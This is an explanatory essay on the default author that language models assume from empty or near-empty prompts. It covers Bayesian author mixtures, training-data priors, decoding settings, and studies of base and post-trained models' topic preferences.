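# Which author a language model assumes when the prompt does not say

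## Base models, hidden authors and what a default is

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for everything that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The models learn from an enormous number of documents, written by novelists, lawyers, programmers, teenagers arguing on forums and, occasionally, automated scripts. It is easier to predict how a page will continue if you know who is writing it, and most pages make that clear within a sentence or two. But a prompt can be a single word, or empty, and show little or nothing about its author. The model still returns probabilities, and these fit some authors better than others. A model's default is what it assumes about the author in such cases.

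People often tell a model very little about who should be speaking, so the default author affects the opinions, period and competence of the text it writes. Defaults also bear on the more theoretical question of whether a model that keeps writing as the same sort of author has a leaning of its own or has only learned which authors are common.

### Training, scoring and activations

During training, the network receives the start of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network so that it would give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls this phase pre-training, and calls a network that has gone through only this phase a base model.

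*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The score for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it after "I really like". A probability of 50% gives a score of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. The average score over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the same process as training a compressor on a very large body of data, since compressing text well and predicting it well are mathematically equivalent.

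Suppose a sentence continues one way in half of all documents and another way in the other half, and the earlier text doesn't indicate which. A model that assigns 50% to each continuation has a log loss of 0.69 every time. A model that assigns 99% to one of them has a loss of almost zero half the time and 4.6 the other half, for an average of about 2.3. So when the context doesn't favor any continuation, the model's best default is to match the frequencies in the training text.

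To generate text with a base model, you draw one token at random according to the model's probabilities, append it to the prompt, and run the model again. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this as the standard procedure.

As the network turns text into probabilities, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These change with every prompt, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property of the text or its author from the activations. They can also add a vector to the activations, which is called steering, and see how the output changes.

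The early phases of training give a base model broad predictive competence and knowledge but do not specify how it should behave, according to Microsoft AI's (2026) report on its model MAI-Thinking-1. Developers shape that behavior in post-training by setting up dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, then adjusting the network so that the Assistant's replies are helpful and accurate. The methods vary. For the open model OLMo-3, *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) lists imitation of example answers, then training on preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Marks and colleagues view the resulting Assistant as one of many personas the model learned in pre-training, where a persona is a bundle of traits, beliefs and aims that the model can give to a speaker or author.

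### Why prediction rewards guessing the author

An example in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates most of the theory. A text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are", and grammar and a little knowledge of vegetables help a lot in predicting the next word. If that word turns out to be "sentient", a model that went on predicting from the average page about root vegetables would do badly, because hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient. The rest of the text depends on what else someone who believes this is likely to believe.

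An author variable is a hidden fact about the writer, such as identity, opinions, date of writing or skill. The prior is the proportion of each kind of writer before considering the prompt. The posterior is the same set of proportions after considering the prompt, and Bayes' rule determines how far they should shift. For example, the word "sentient" in a prompt shifts the proportions towards cranks, humorists and perhaps a few philosophers of mind. A default is the mix of writers that remains when the prompt barely changes the prior.

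Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors are A-type and believe one set of propositions, a third are B-type and believe a different set, and a third are O-type and believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions that the author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small network on them without author labels.

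When Andreas then sampled new articles from the network, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and the remaining 36% fitted only an O-type author. The network had learned the mix of author types, close to one third each, rather than a single set of beliefs about the toy world, and it mostly kept to one author within an article. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy, so the activations encoded the author type. Setting the network's starting activations to their average over A-type articles made it produce A-type propositions 89% of the time.

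This test is very favorable to the theory, since it has three clearly distinct types of author and nothing else to learn. Evidence from real text is messier. The best case Andreas cites is a network that Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews. They never showed it the star ratings, yet a single number among its activations predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting that number to an extreme value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Another case concerns truthfulness. Lin, Hilton and Evans asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a generic prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose to 58%, though the prompt supplied no facts about the questions, and a prompt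 full of conspiracy theories pushed it below 20%. That looks a lot like a change of author, though 42% of the professor's answers were still not truthful. Models of that generation could also produce narrators who contradicted themselves, such as one who had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died but whose mother always made it for her as a child. Andreas acknowledges that the experiments cover only small parts of an author's state and are all in English.

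Real authors also write for purposes other than stating their beliefs. Andreas borrows a standard scheme from philosophy and computer science in which an agent has beliefs about the current state of the world, desires that rank possible future states, and intentions about how to reach the states it prefers. Some intentions are to communicate, and these produce text. In this scheme, a person first gets beliefs and desires from the world, then forms an intention, and then writes the training document to carry it out.

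A model narrows down the author as it generates text, rather than picking one first. Each sampled token adds a little information about the author, partly by chance, and later tokens have to fit it. In Andreas's words, the model "does not begin with a commitment to any specific set of beliefs". If the first proposition in a sampled article happens to be one that only A-type and O-type authors hold, it rules out a B-type author, who was possible until then.

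Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the same point with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last response, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. They argue that a model likewise keeps many candidates for its own character and narrows them as the conversation goes on.

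"No commitment" is safest as a description of base models. Given an open-ended prompt, the post-trained models that Asvin G. and Lindsey studied had largely settled on a topic before producing the first token of their reply, while the base models had not. When the researchers wrote the opening of the reply themselves, on a different topic, the post-trained models' predictions became less certain. Settling on a topic is still a smaller commitment than settling on a set of beliefs.

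### What counts as a default

An empty prompt contains either nothing or only the marker that opens every training document. The text a base model writes from it is a sample from the distribution the model learned over the whole training collection, like the samples from Andreas's encyclopedia.

A near-empty prompt contains a word or a punctuation mark but no topic and no named speaker. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models minimal, topic-neutral inputs and found that each model family had its own strong topic preferences. Even a near-empty prompt gives a little evidence about the kind of text it belongs to, since an opening curly bracket is far more common in code than in personal letters.

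A prompt can also contain plenty of text and still fit several authors. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. Instead of writing a poem, the model closed the quotation mark and some brackets and filled in a Python version number, as if the sentence sat inside a Jupyter notebook, a file format in which programmers mix code and notes. The words alone fit both a person asking for a poem and a programmer who had saved that request in a file. Such a prompt rules out most of the world's authors but leaves a handful, so it may bring out a different author than an empty prompt does in the same model.

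People also use "default" for different quantities. It can mean the whole distribution of probabilities over authors, which was roughly 31, 33 and 36 percent in the encyclopedia, or only the most likely author, which was the O-type. Someone who reported only that the network's default author believes everything would correctly identify the most likely author but would be wrong about 64% of the samples. If the split had been 97, 2 and 1 percent, the same report would have been wrong about only 3%.

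Greedy decoding can make an even split between authors look like a firm choice, because it always takes the most probable next token and so gives the same text on every run. It can also miss the most common author. For example, if one kind of author has a 40% probability and always begins with "The", while another has 60% but spreads over hundreds of different openings, greedy decoding will start with "The" and the less likely author will be reported as the default.

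Finally, "default" can mean the value that the activations encode, which need not match a count of samples. Andreas took the 98% reading at the fifth token, when some evidence was already available. Before the first proposition, every article starts from the same activations, so a probe at that point would give the same reading for all of them. A probe forced to choose among three labels would output one author even if the network encoded an even split or nothing about authors. Shanahan and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether a model explicitly represents its candidate characters internally. A probe reading therefore needs a further test, such as steering, to show that the encoded value affects what the model writes.

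### The predictor and the agents it imitates

In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) distinguishes a network from the authors it produces. The network is a simulator, a rule for continuing text, and the characters and authors who appear when the rule runs are simulacra. On this view, if a model had a lopsided default and wrote like a cheerful programmer whenever it had nothing to go on, it would be a mistake to conclude that the model itself was a cheerful programmer.

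A network that generates text can be compared to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who fails an exam and one who passes, but we attribute each result to the student, not to physics. Likewise, one network can continue a speech by a zealot and then a rebuttal by the zealot's opponent, so it makes little sense to attribute either set of aims to the network. janus generalises this into the "prediction orthogonality thesis", the claim that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, pursued with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power.

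Calling a language model a "simulator" means that repeated sampling produces text that develops the way a given writer's text would. The word is slightly unfortunate because it suggests a miniature writer inside the network, whereas the claim is only about the text and not about how the network produces it.

Part of the argument is that during pre-training the network's own output never comes back to it as input, so nothing rewards it for pushing a text towards one outcome rather than another. A hidden role-player with reasons for preferring certain roles would be an additional hypothesis, and janus had seen no evidence for it. Shanahan and colleagues deny outright that the simulator has any beliefs, preferences or goals of its own. But the argument in *Simulators* is conditional on training producing a network that only predicts, and post-training rewards output for its results. Whether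 any network has goals apart from those of its characters remains in dispute, and Marks and colleagues leave the question open for today's assistants.

The physics comparison also leaves a gap where defaults come in. Physics needs a starting state, and a prompt is a very incomplete one. janus concedes that most training text leaves the process behind it severely underdetermined, so the learned rule has to supply whatever the prompt omits. Three questions then arise about any particular model:

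1. Which author does it assume when the prompt leaves the matter open, and with what spread of probabilities?
2. Can researchers read that assumption from the model's activations, before it has written anything?
3. If the same author keeps turning up in one context after another, does that show a goal belonging to the network, or only that such authors were common in what it learned from?

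## How a predictor fills in an unspecified author

Suppose every document in the training text came about in two steps. First an author of some type turned up, with a probability equal to how common that type is, and then the author wrote. The best prediction of the next token is then an average over author types. Each type has its own probabilities for what comes next, and each counts in proportion to how well it fits the prompt. With x for the prompt and a for an author type:

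P(next token | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) × P(next token | x, a)

The first factor, P(a | x), is the posterior probability of author a given the prompt x. By Bayes' rule, it equals the prior P(a) times the likelihood P(x | a), rescaled so that the posteriors add up to 1. The likelihood is the probability that such an author would have written the prompt. An empty prompt gives no evidence about the author, so the posterior equals the prior, and the first token is drawn from the mix of authors weighted by the prior.

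Theorists have written this formula many times, replacing the author with other hidden causes. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) uses the speaker's beliefs. In its example, the text "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." might come from the Viking hero Ragnar Loðbrók or from a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. Coffee reviewers are presumably far more common on the web, but Ragnar is so much more likely to write those two sentences that he is still the more probable author. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a "concept" that runs through a whole document, such as the usual order of facts in a Wikipedia biography. *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2023) uses the intention behind a message.

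As algebra, the formula is almost empty. It is the law of total probability, and it would hold just as well if a stood for the author's star sign. It gets its content from three assumptions:

- The network has learned the training distribution exactly. Xie and colleagues assume this outright, and Jiang derives it from unlimited data and a large enough network.
- Each document has one author, who stays the same throughout. Forum threads, interviews and wikis obviously break this.
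- The author behind the prompt is one of the types in the training text. When Xie and colleagues prompted a small network with text from five concepts that were absent from its training data, it failed to continue the pattern.

Some versions, such as *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), drop x from the second factor. This adds the assumption that once the hidden cause is known, the prompt gives no further help in predicting the next token. That can't hold for authors, because the next token depends on the text so far even when the author is known.

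Text can also be described without a hidden cause. If a story opens in a bar, the word "bar" affects which words are likely much later. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives two ways to model this: distant words depend on each other directly, or each document has a hidden context that changes all its probabilities. A theorem of de Finetti's makes the two descriptions equivalent if the order of the observations doesn't matter. Word order does matter in language, so *Deep de Finetti* (2023) claims only that the equivalence holds approximately, for aspects such as topic. The same is probably true of an author's opinions or skill, since they show throughout a text in no fixed order.

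### Three authors and one word

In an invented training set, encyclopedia writers have a prior of 0.5, forum posters 0.3 and novelists 0.2. The prompt is "Actually,". An encyclopedia writer opens a text that way with probability 0.001, a forum poster with 0.02 and a novelist with 0.01. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.0005, 0.006 and 0.002. Dividing these by their sum, 0.0085, gives posteriors of about 0.06, 0.71 and 0.24, so the encyclopedia writer goes from the most probable author to the least probable.

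Now let the model continue. Say a forum poster follows "Actually," with "you're" 5% of the time, a novelist 1% and an encyclopedia writer 0.01%. The formula gives "you're" a probability of 0.71 × 0.05 + 0.24 × 0.01, plus a negligible amount from the encyclopedia writer, or about 3.8%. For "she", let the figures be 1% for the forum poster, 8% for the novelist and 0.5% for the encyclopedia writer, which gives about 2.6%. Either token could come up in a given run. With similar invented figures for one more token, the posteriors develop as follows:

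| Text so far | Encyclopedia writer | Forum poster | Novelist |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Actually, | 6% | 71% | 24% |
| Actually, you're | under 0.1% | 94% | 6% |
| Actually, you're wrong | under 0.1% | 99% | 1% |
| Actually, she | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| Actually, she had | 0.5% | 4% | 96% |

Two tokens are enough to settle the author, and two runs from the same prompt settle on different ones. About 71% of runs from "Actually," become forum posts. As Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shaking the foundations*, sampling from such a mixture is equivalent to sampling the hidden cause first and then sampling from what that cause produces. The finished texts therefore have the same statistics as if an author had been chosen at random before the model wrote anything. The network never makes that choice, since each token it samples is fed back in as evidence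 about the author.

Ortega and colleagues mainly study how this feedback goes wrong. In their example, one box contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box containing it. A model learns from records of the expert's games and then has to play without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random and becomes certain that the prize is inside, because the box the expert chose always contained the prize. The correct probability is still one half. They propose treating the model's own choices as interventions that carry no information about the hidden cause, which in this example is the prize's location.

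That remedy would work badly for authorship. The weights on the possible authors would stay at 6, 71 and 24 after every token, so the author could change in mid-sentence. The model also can't be wrong about who "really" wrote the text, because there is no such fact. But the error does apply to what the author is supposed to know. If a run happens to turn into a doctor's letter about a patient, the model will predict a doctor's confidence in the diagnosis, even though no doctor has examined anyone.

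### Sampling, temperature and greedy decoding

How closely runs match the posteriors depends on how you pick tokens. Temperature (T) raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, and below 1 the likely tokens become more likely and the rest less likely. As T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Suppose each of the three authors always followed "Actually," with a single token that the other two never used. At temperature 1, the model would continue as the forum poster in 71% of runs, the novelist in 24% and the encyclopedia writer in 6%. At temperature 0.5, these would change to 89%, 10% and 0.6%. With greedy decoding, it would continue as the forum poster every time.

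Andreas's network produced the three author types in 31, 33 and 36 percent of its samples. If each type had had one typical opening, greedy decoding would have produced the 36 percent type on every run, even though it was only slightly more common than the others.

Xie and colleagues note that people in practice use either greedy decoding or nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to some total probability. With a 90% cutoff, nucleus sampling would produce the forum poster in 75% of runs, the novelist in 25%, and the encyclopedia writer in none. All these settings act on tokens, not authors, so they can also favor the author with the most predictable opening. Anyone who wants the default distribution has to sample at temperature 1 or read the probabilities directly.

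### What the prior counts

Merrill and colleagues define their prior as the probability that a speaker contributing to the corpus has certain beliefs. This differs from the share of the world's population that has those beliefs. "Contributing" must also be read loosely, because the prior covers any voice in the text, whoever typed it. The lines about swords, for example, come from the Wikipedia page on a poem in Ragnar's voice, so Ragnar counts as a speaker even though he never posted anything.

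Developers then change the mix of training text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training on 23.8 trillion curated tokens, with special curation to preserve science, mathematics and code. Before post-training, a midtraining phase adds material on competitive programming, software engineering and the use of computer terminals. A model trained on this mix should assign programmers a much higher prior than their share of web authors, let alone their share of the world's population. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), which discusses models for health records, notes that sampling some sources more often than others has the same kind of effect. Developers don't have to choose the proportions themselves, since a method called DoReMi learns them using a proxy model.

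The effect of document length on an author's prior depends on where the context comes from. In a training set of one novel with 100,000 tokens and 1,000 forum posts with 100 tokens each, the novelist wrote half of all tokens. If the context marks the start of a document, the novelist's prior is one in 1,001, or 0.1%, because the novel has only one opening. If the developers cut long documents into pieces of 2,000 tokens and treat each piece as a document, the novelist has 50 of the 1,050 openings, or about 5%. If the context is an excerpt from a random place in the training text, the novelist's prior is 50%. Training on the novel four times raises the prior at the start of an uncut document to 0.4% and the prior for a random excerpt to 80%. Using a quality filter to remove nine in ten forum posts instead raises them to about 1% and 91%.

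So the same network can have several priors, depending on what kind of emptiness the prompt presents.

### What an "empty" context is

Developers usually train language models on fixed-length sequences packed with documents. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) describes the standard scheme, in which an end marker follows each document and the last document is cut off where the sequence is full. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on 2,048-token sequences packed this way, and *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) notes that nothing prevented the model from using one document to predict the next. So when GPT-3 predicted the start of a document, its context was usually unrelated text followed by an end marker.

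If training documents are packed together in random order, the previous document carries no information about the next author, and an ideal predictor ignores it. But developers can also group documents from the same source or place similar documents next to each other, which makes the previous document good evidence about the next author. A network trained this way should predict more code after code, even across an end marker. Many developers block attention between documents, so the network can't use anything before the boundary.

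Some models have a special token that opens every sequence. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) finds no consistent pattern in which open models use one and, in its own training runs, little difference in benchmark performance. The token matters more for studying defaults, because a network computes its prediction at the position of the last token and so needs at least one token of input. A model with an opening token can be given that token alone as an empty prompt. For a model without one, the closest substitute is an end marker.

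Leaving out the opening token is risky if the network always had it in training. Language models tend to direct much of their attention to the first position, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that if a network was trained with a fixed opening token, removing the token also removes the sink. The network is then in a state that never occurred in training, and its output may reflect the disruption more than the prior. A similar problem arises if the developers leave the first token of each document out of the loss, because the network is then never trained to make the prediction that an empty prompt requires.

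A few developers give the network each document's source so that it doesn't have to infer it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts the web address before each document and removes the addresses near the end of training, so that the model also works without them. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) tests its models with an empty slot for the source. That prompt is also empty, but the empty slot indicates that the source was withheld.

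### How closely trained networks follow the formula

In clean settings, trained networks match an ideal predictor very closely. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from artificial random processes. They knew the rules of each process, so they could calculate how uncertain an ideal predictor would be at every position, starting with the first token. During training, the networks' loss at each position converged to the uncertainty calculated for the ideal predictor.

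But models with equal loss can differ greatly in how well they infer the source of a short prompt, which is where defaults matter most. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) trained networks on strings from 32 artificial grammars. For some networks, labels identifying the grammar preceded half the strings. On unlabelled strings, all the networks had practically the same loss at each position. Given a five-token prompt, the network trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, and the one trained with full labels 0%. With 25 tokens, the figures were 82% and 83%. After five tokens, probes of the activations in networks trained with detailed labels identified the grammar at about the rate of chance. Similarly, the web addresses in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* improved results only when the prompt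 contained several worked examples.

Large models also deviate from an ideal predictor in other ways. An ideal predictor's forecast stays the same when averaged over all the ways it might continue a text. In the three-author example, the forum poster's average share stays at 71% however long the continuations are. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this property on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using simple artificial data whose order didn't matter. It held for short continuations, but the forecasts drifted over longer ones, and they concluded that the models' learning from context is not Bayesian. Their data had no authors, but if the drift extends to authors, a default measured on long samples will differ from one measured on the first few tokens.

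That verdict seems too strong in general, because a modified Bayesian account fits some models' behavior well. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave post-trained models up to 128 example answers from personas such as a narcissist or a psychopath, then asked whether the model would make a given statement. For an ideal predictor, each example adds the same amount to the log odds of the persona. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log odds grew more slowly, in proportion to the number of examples raised to a power below 1. Activation steering shifted them by a constant, as a different prior would. When the account included both effects, its predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual ones on steering strengths left out of the fitting. The account has four free parameters and the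 data are averages that follow a smooth S-curve, so a high correlation was perhaps not that hard to get.

The slower growth makes a strong default harder to override. If the log odds against a persona double, an ideal predictor needs twice as many examples to overcome them. A predictor whose evidence grows as the square root of the number of examples would need four times as many.

*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model predicts from only the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging. Such a model would continue "Actually," as a forum poster on every run, even at temperature 1. The even split in Andreas's samples is evidence against this for that small network, but it doesn't rule it out for larger ones.

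### Prompts that stay ambiguous

A longer prompt helps a model identify the author only if the candidate authors would have written it differently. Suppose that 70% of the people who write about baking hold one political view and 30% hold another, and that both groups write recipes in exactly the same way. Recipes then provide no evidence about the author's politics, so the odds are still 70 to 30 after a hundred pages of them. If the text then turns to an election, the model has only these prior odds for predicting which view the author will express.

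Real groups seldom write exactly the same way, and small differences compound. If each token is 1% more probable from one author than from another, 500 tokens shift the odds toward the first by a factor of about 145.

Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of examples in a prompt grows, the model's predictions become as good as if it knew the right concept, provided that each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural jumps between examples remove. If a rival concept is too similar for this condition to hold, it must also produce nearly the same text, so confusing the two reduces accuracy only slightly. This result applies only to text of the same kind as the prompt. The two groups of bakers write similar recipes, so confusing them matters little when the model predicts another recipe, but the result does not cover what they would write about the election.

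Jiang measures a prompt's ambiguity, ε, as the probability, given the prompt, of intentions other than the writer's own. The model's probabilities for the reply differ from those under the writer's intention by at most ε. For a forum poster who wrote "Actually,", ε is 0.29, but the actual error can be much smaller. For example, the model gave "you're" a probability of 3.8%, while the poster would have given it 5%. For an encyclopedia writer with the same prompt, ε is 0.94, so the bound is almost useless.

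Jiang also argues that two independent messages with the same intention have a joint ambiguity of ε₁ × ε₂. This is roughly right when both numbers are small, but it fails for the bakers. If two equally common authors would write every message identically, each message has an ambiguity of 0.5, and any number of messages together still has an ambiguity of 0.5. A token that one author would write more often than the other breaks the tie, whether it comes from the prompt or from the model's own sampling.

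## What models write when given almost nothing

If a base model has learned the mix of authors in its training text, its output after a near-empty prompt should reflect that mix. Kwon and Zou collected 256,000 such outputs from 16 open models in four families. The outputs differed enough between families that a simple classifier identified the family from a single text 80% of the time. But all 16 models had gone through post-training, so their outputs are limited evidence about base models.

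### Topics and difficulty

Kwon and Zou wrote 36 prompts, six in each of six styles. The styles were conversational openers ("Actually,"), invitations to reason ("Let's think step by step."), vague statements ("I want to talk about something."), vague questions ("Shall we explore something?"), academic openings ("This article presents") and bare punctuation. Each of the 16 models continued randomly chosen prompts 16,000 times, writing up to 4,096 tokens each time. One of those models, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled every text by subject.

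The prompts left out the chat template, the markers that show whose turn it is in a conversation. With the template, models often treat "Let's think step by step." as a message from a user and ask what the user would like to think through. The template also makes different models write more alike. When asked for a metaphor about time, 14 models with the template mostly called time a river or a weaver. Without it, they also called time a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

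The unformatted texts covered 123 subjects with at least 50 texts each, from archaeology to fashion, in very different proportions:

| Model family | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts graded advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama (Meta) | under 19.9% | 1.9% | 27.6% |

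GPT-OSS wrote about programming in 27.1% of its texts and mathematics in 24.6%. Llama wrote literature most often, at 9.1%, with psychology at 7.6% and philosophy at 6.7%. Qwen produced a large cluster of multiple-choice exam questions. Programming and mathematics were among the top five subjects for every family. Within those subjects, GPT-OSS favored algorithm design and number theory, Llama and Qwen favored Python, and DeepSeek favored Fortran, an old scientific programming language.

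Claude Opus 4.5 graded 31,732 of the programming and mathematics texts as basic, intermediate, advanced or expert. The expert level includes problems from contests and job interviews, which GPT-OSS often wrote. One of its texts works through a problem it identifies as coming from the USA Computing Olympiad. When Gemini 2.5 Flash did the grading instead, the differences between model families shrank, but GPT-OSS still wrote the most difficult material.

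The labels in these profiles describe the subjects of the texts. A page of algebra could come from a teacher, a pupil or a textbook, so the labels don't establish that GPT-OSS writes as a contest programmer or Llama as a novelist. They also don't measure what a model can do. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its texts, yet Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the other families on legal benchmarks.

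The main pattern held up well in two checks. Three models agreed on the subject of a text only 63% of the time, but many disagreements were between related subjects, such as biology and medicine, and the ranking of subjects hardly changed. When the prompts were split in half, with every style in both halves, the results were also nearly the same.

The style of the prompt matters more. Programming and mathematics were the most common topics after conversational openers, invitations to reason and bare punctuation. Academic openings brought more medicine and biology, as expected, because "The findings demonstrate" is strong evidence that the text is a research abstract. The overall percentages therefore depend partly on giving each style a sixth of the prompts. The punctuation marks come closest to an empty prompt, and they also lead to programming and mathematics, which suggests that "Let's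 think step by step." doesn't explain the whole effect.

Kwon and Zou also sampled at temperature 1 but with a 90% nucleus cutoff, so rare kinds of text probably appear less often in their data than they would under the models' full probabilities.

### Texts that got stuck

About 6.8% of the texts repeated themselves. Kwon and Zou call a text degenerate if it contains a phrase of at least ten characters that repeats at least five times in a row and fills at least 5% of the output. In more than 96% of these cases, the repetition continued until the text reached its maximum length. Repetition occurred in 1.9% of DeepSeek's texts and 10.3% of Qwen's.

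The repeated phrases differed by family too. In GPT-OSS, a third of them were empty code blocks. Some of Llama's were invitations to follow social media accounts. In one text, the Facebook and Instagram accounts were real and still online in January 2026. Phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in about 27% of the degenerate texts from both GPT-OSS and Qwen, but in only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. Qwen usually added emojis to these phrases, while GPT-OSS never did.

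Hardly any human author writes the same sentence over and over, so the repetition is a failure of prediction rather than evidence about an assumed author. The repeated phrases may still be clues to the training text. The polite ones sound like the end of a chat, although the prompts had no chat markers. One text from DeepSeek was formatted as a data file, with a mathematics question from "human" and a solution from "gpt". DeepSeek may have memorised this record from its training data or invented a plausible one. Either way, it was continuing a kind of document in which a GPT model had written the answers.

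### None of the sixteen was a base model

The appendix to Kwon and Zou's paper lists every model as "Instruct", "Reasoning" or "Hybrid", which are all post-trained types. OpenAI's model card for *gpt-oss* likewise describes post-training for reasoning and tool use. So when Kwon and Zou say that the outputs reflect a distribution "acquired during training", that has to include both pre-training and post-training. GPT-OSS may write so much code because its pre-training text was full of code, because its post-training rewarded solving programming problems, or both. Kwon and Zou's guess that Qwen was trained on a lot of exam questions is plausible, but it doesn't indicate in which phase.

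Models in the same family tend to write about similar subjects, which is weak evidence that pre-training matters a lot. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions of subjects, the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-235B scored 0.93, despite different post-training. The two sizes of GPT-OSS scored 0.94. But developers may reuse post-training data within a family, which could also explain the similarity.

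Marks and colleagues give more direct evidence. They say that in their experience, post-trained models write very much like base models when the text isn't formatted as a chat. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the unformatted request for a cat poem as part of a Jupyter notebook.

The model put a backslash before the quotation mark it added after the request. This file format uses a backslash to mark a quotation inside a longer string. So in the document Claude was continuing, the request for a poem was a quotation, perhaps from code that sends requests to a language model.

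This is a single sample, and Marks and colleagues don't show the base model's continuation of the same sentence. They also report exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given a document that opened as a list of instructions for making anthrax, and its predictions of coin flips leaned towards outcomes that the Assistant prefers. Post-training has some effect outside chats, so subject counts from post-trained models are at best an approximate guide to the base models.

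The obvious remedy is to give the same 36 prompts to the base and post-trained versions of each model. GPT-OSS also has a makeshift base model. VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* reports that Jack Morris, a PhD student at Cornell Tech, reworked the smaller GPT-OSS model to remove its reasoning behavior and let it write freely again. The reworked model's defaults might differ from those of the original base model, though, since the reworking may also have changed them.

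### Fifty answers to "Think of a food"

Asvin G. and Lindsey compared a base model with its post-trained version, using eight narrower prompts. In one, they asked the model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. In the others, they asked for a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. For each prompt, they sampled 50 completions at temperature 1 from each version of Llama-3.1-70B, then counted how many different topics appeared and how often the most common one appeared.

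In all eight categories, the post-trained version used fewer topics and repeated its favorite more often. The base model's wider spread is expected of a model that matches frequencies, since people write about many foods. Post-training gives a model much less reason to match them, because if haggis and apples would both make a good answer, it loses nothing by always picking haggis.

So the same result can mean different things in a base model and a post-trained model. If a base model chose pizza in 45 of 50 samples, it would be reasonable to suspect that pizza dominated similar passages in its training text. If a post-trained model did the same, pizza might have been only slightly more common than the alternatives, or no more common.

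The difference also shows up when researchers start the answer themselves, for example with "Haggis is". An opening on an unplanned topic makes the post-trained model less certain about the rest of the answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey found the opposite pattern in the base model, which was more certain about the rest when the question had been about any food than when it had been about haggis. This makes sense if the base model had not already settled on another food.

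This concentration is strongest in chats. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured uncertainty as entropy, which is 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens. The post-trained Llama's median entropy per token was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text without a chat template. Kwon and Zou's setup probably falls between these two cases. They used no template, but after the first few tokens the models were continuing their own text, which Asvin G. and Lindsey found lowers a post-trained model's uncertainty even outside chats.

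The test is small, with one pair of models and eight prompts, and it measures which topic the models choose rather than which author they assume. The prompts also don't specify the kind of document, so a base model could answer "Think of a food" or continue it as a quiz, a worksheet or a party game.

### Asking the speaker who it is

Researchers have also asked about the author directly. In 2026, they gave nine base models 22 questions about identity, such as "who do you work for lol", and sampled eight answers to each. Each question was presented as a dialogue between "User" and "Assistant". Most of the models named GPT more often than any other AI system. Pythia, the oldest, did not, and two Qwen 3.5 base models often named Qwen.

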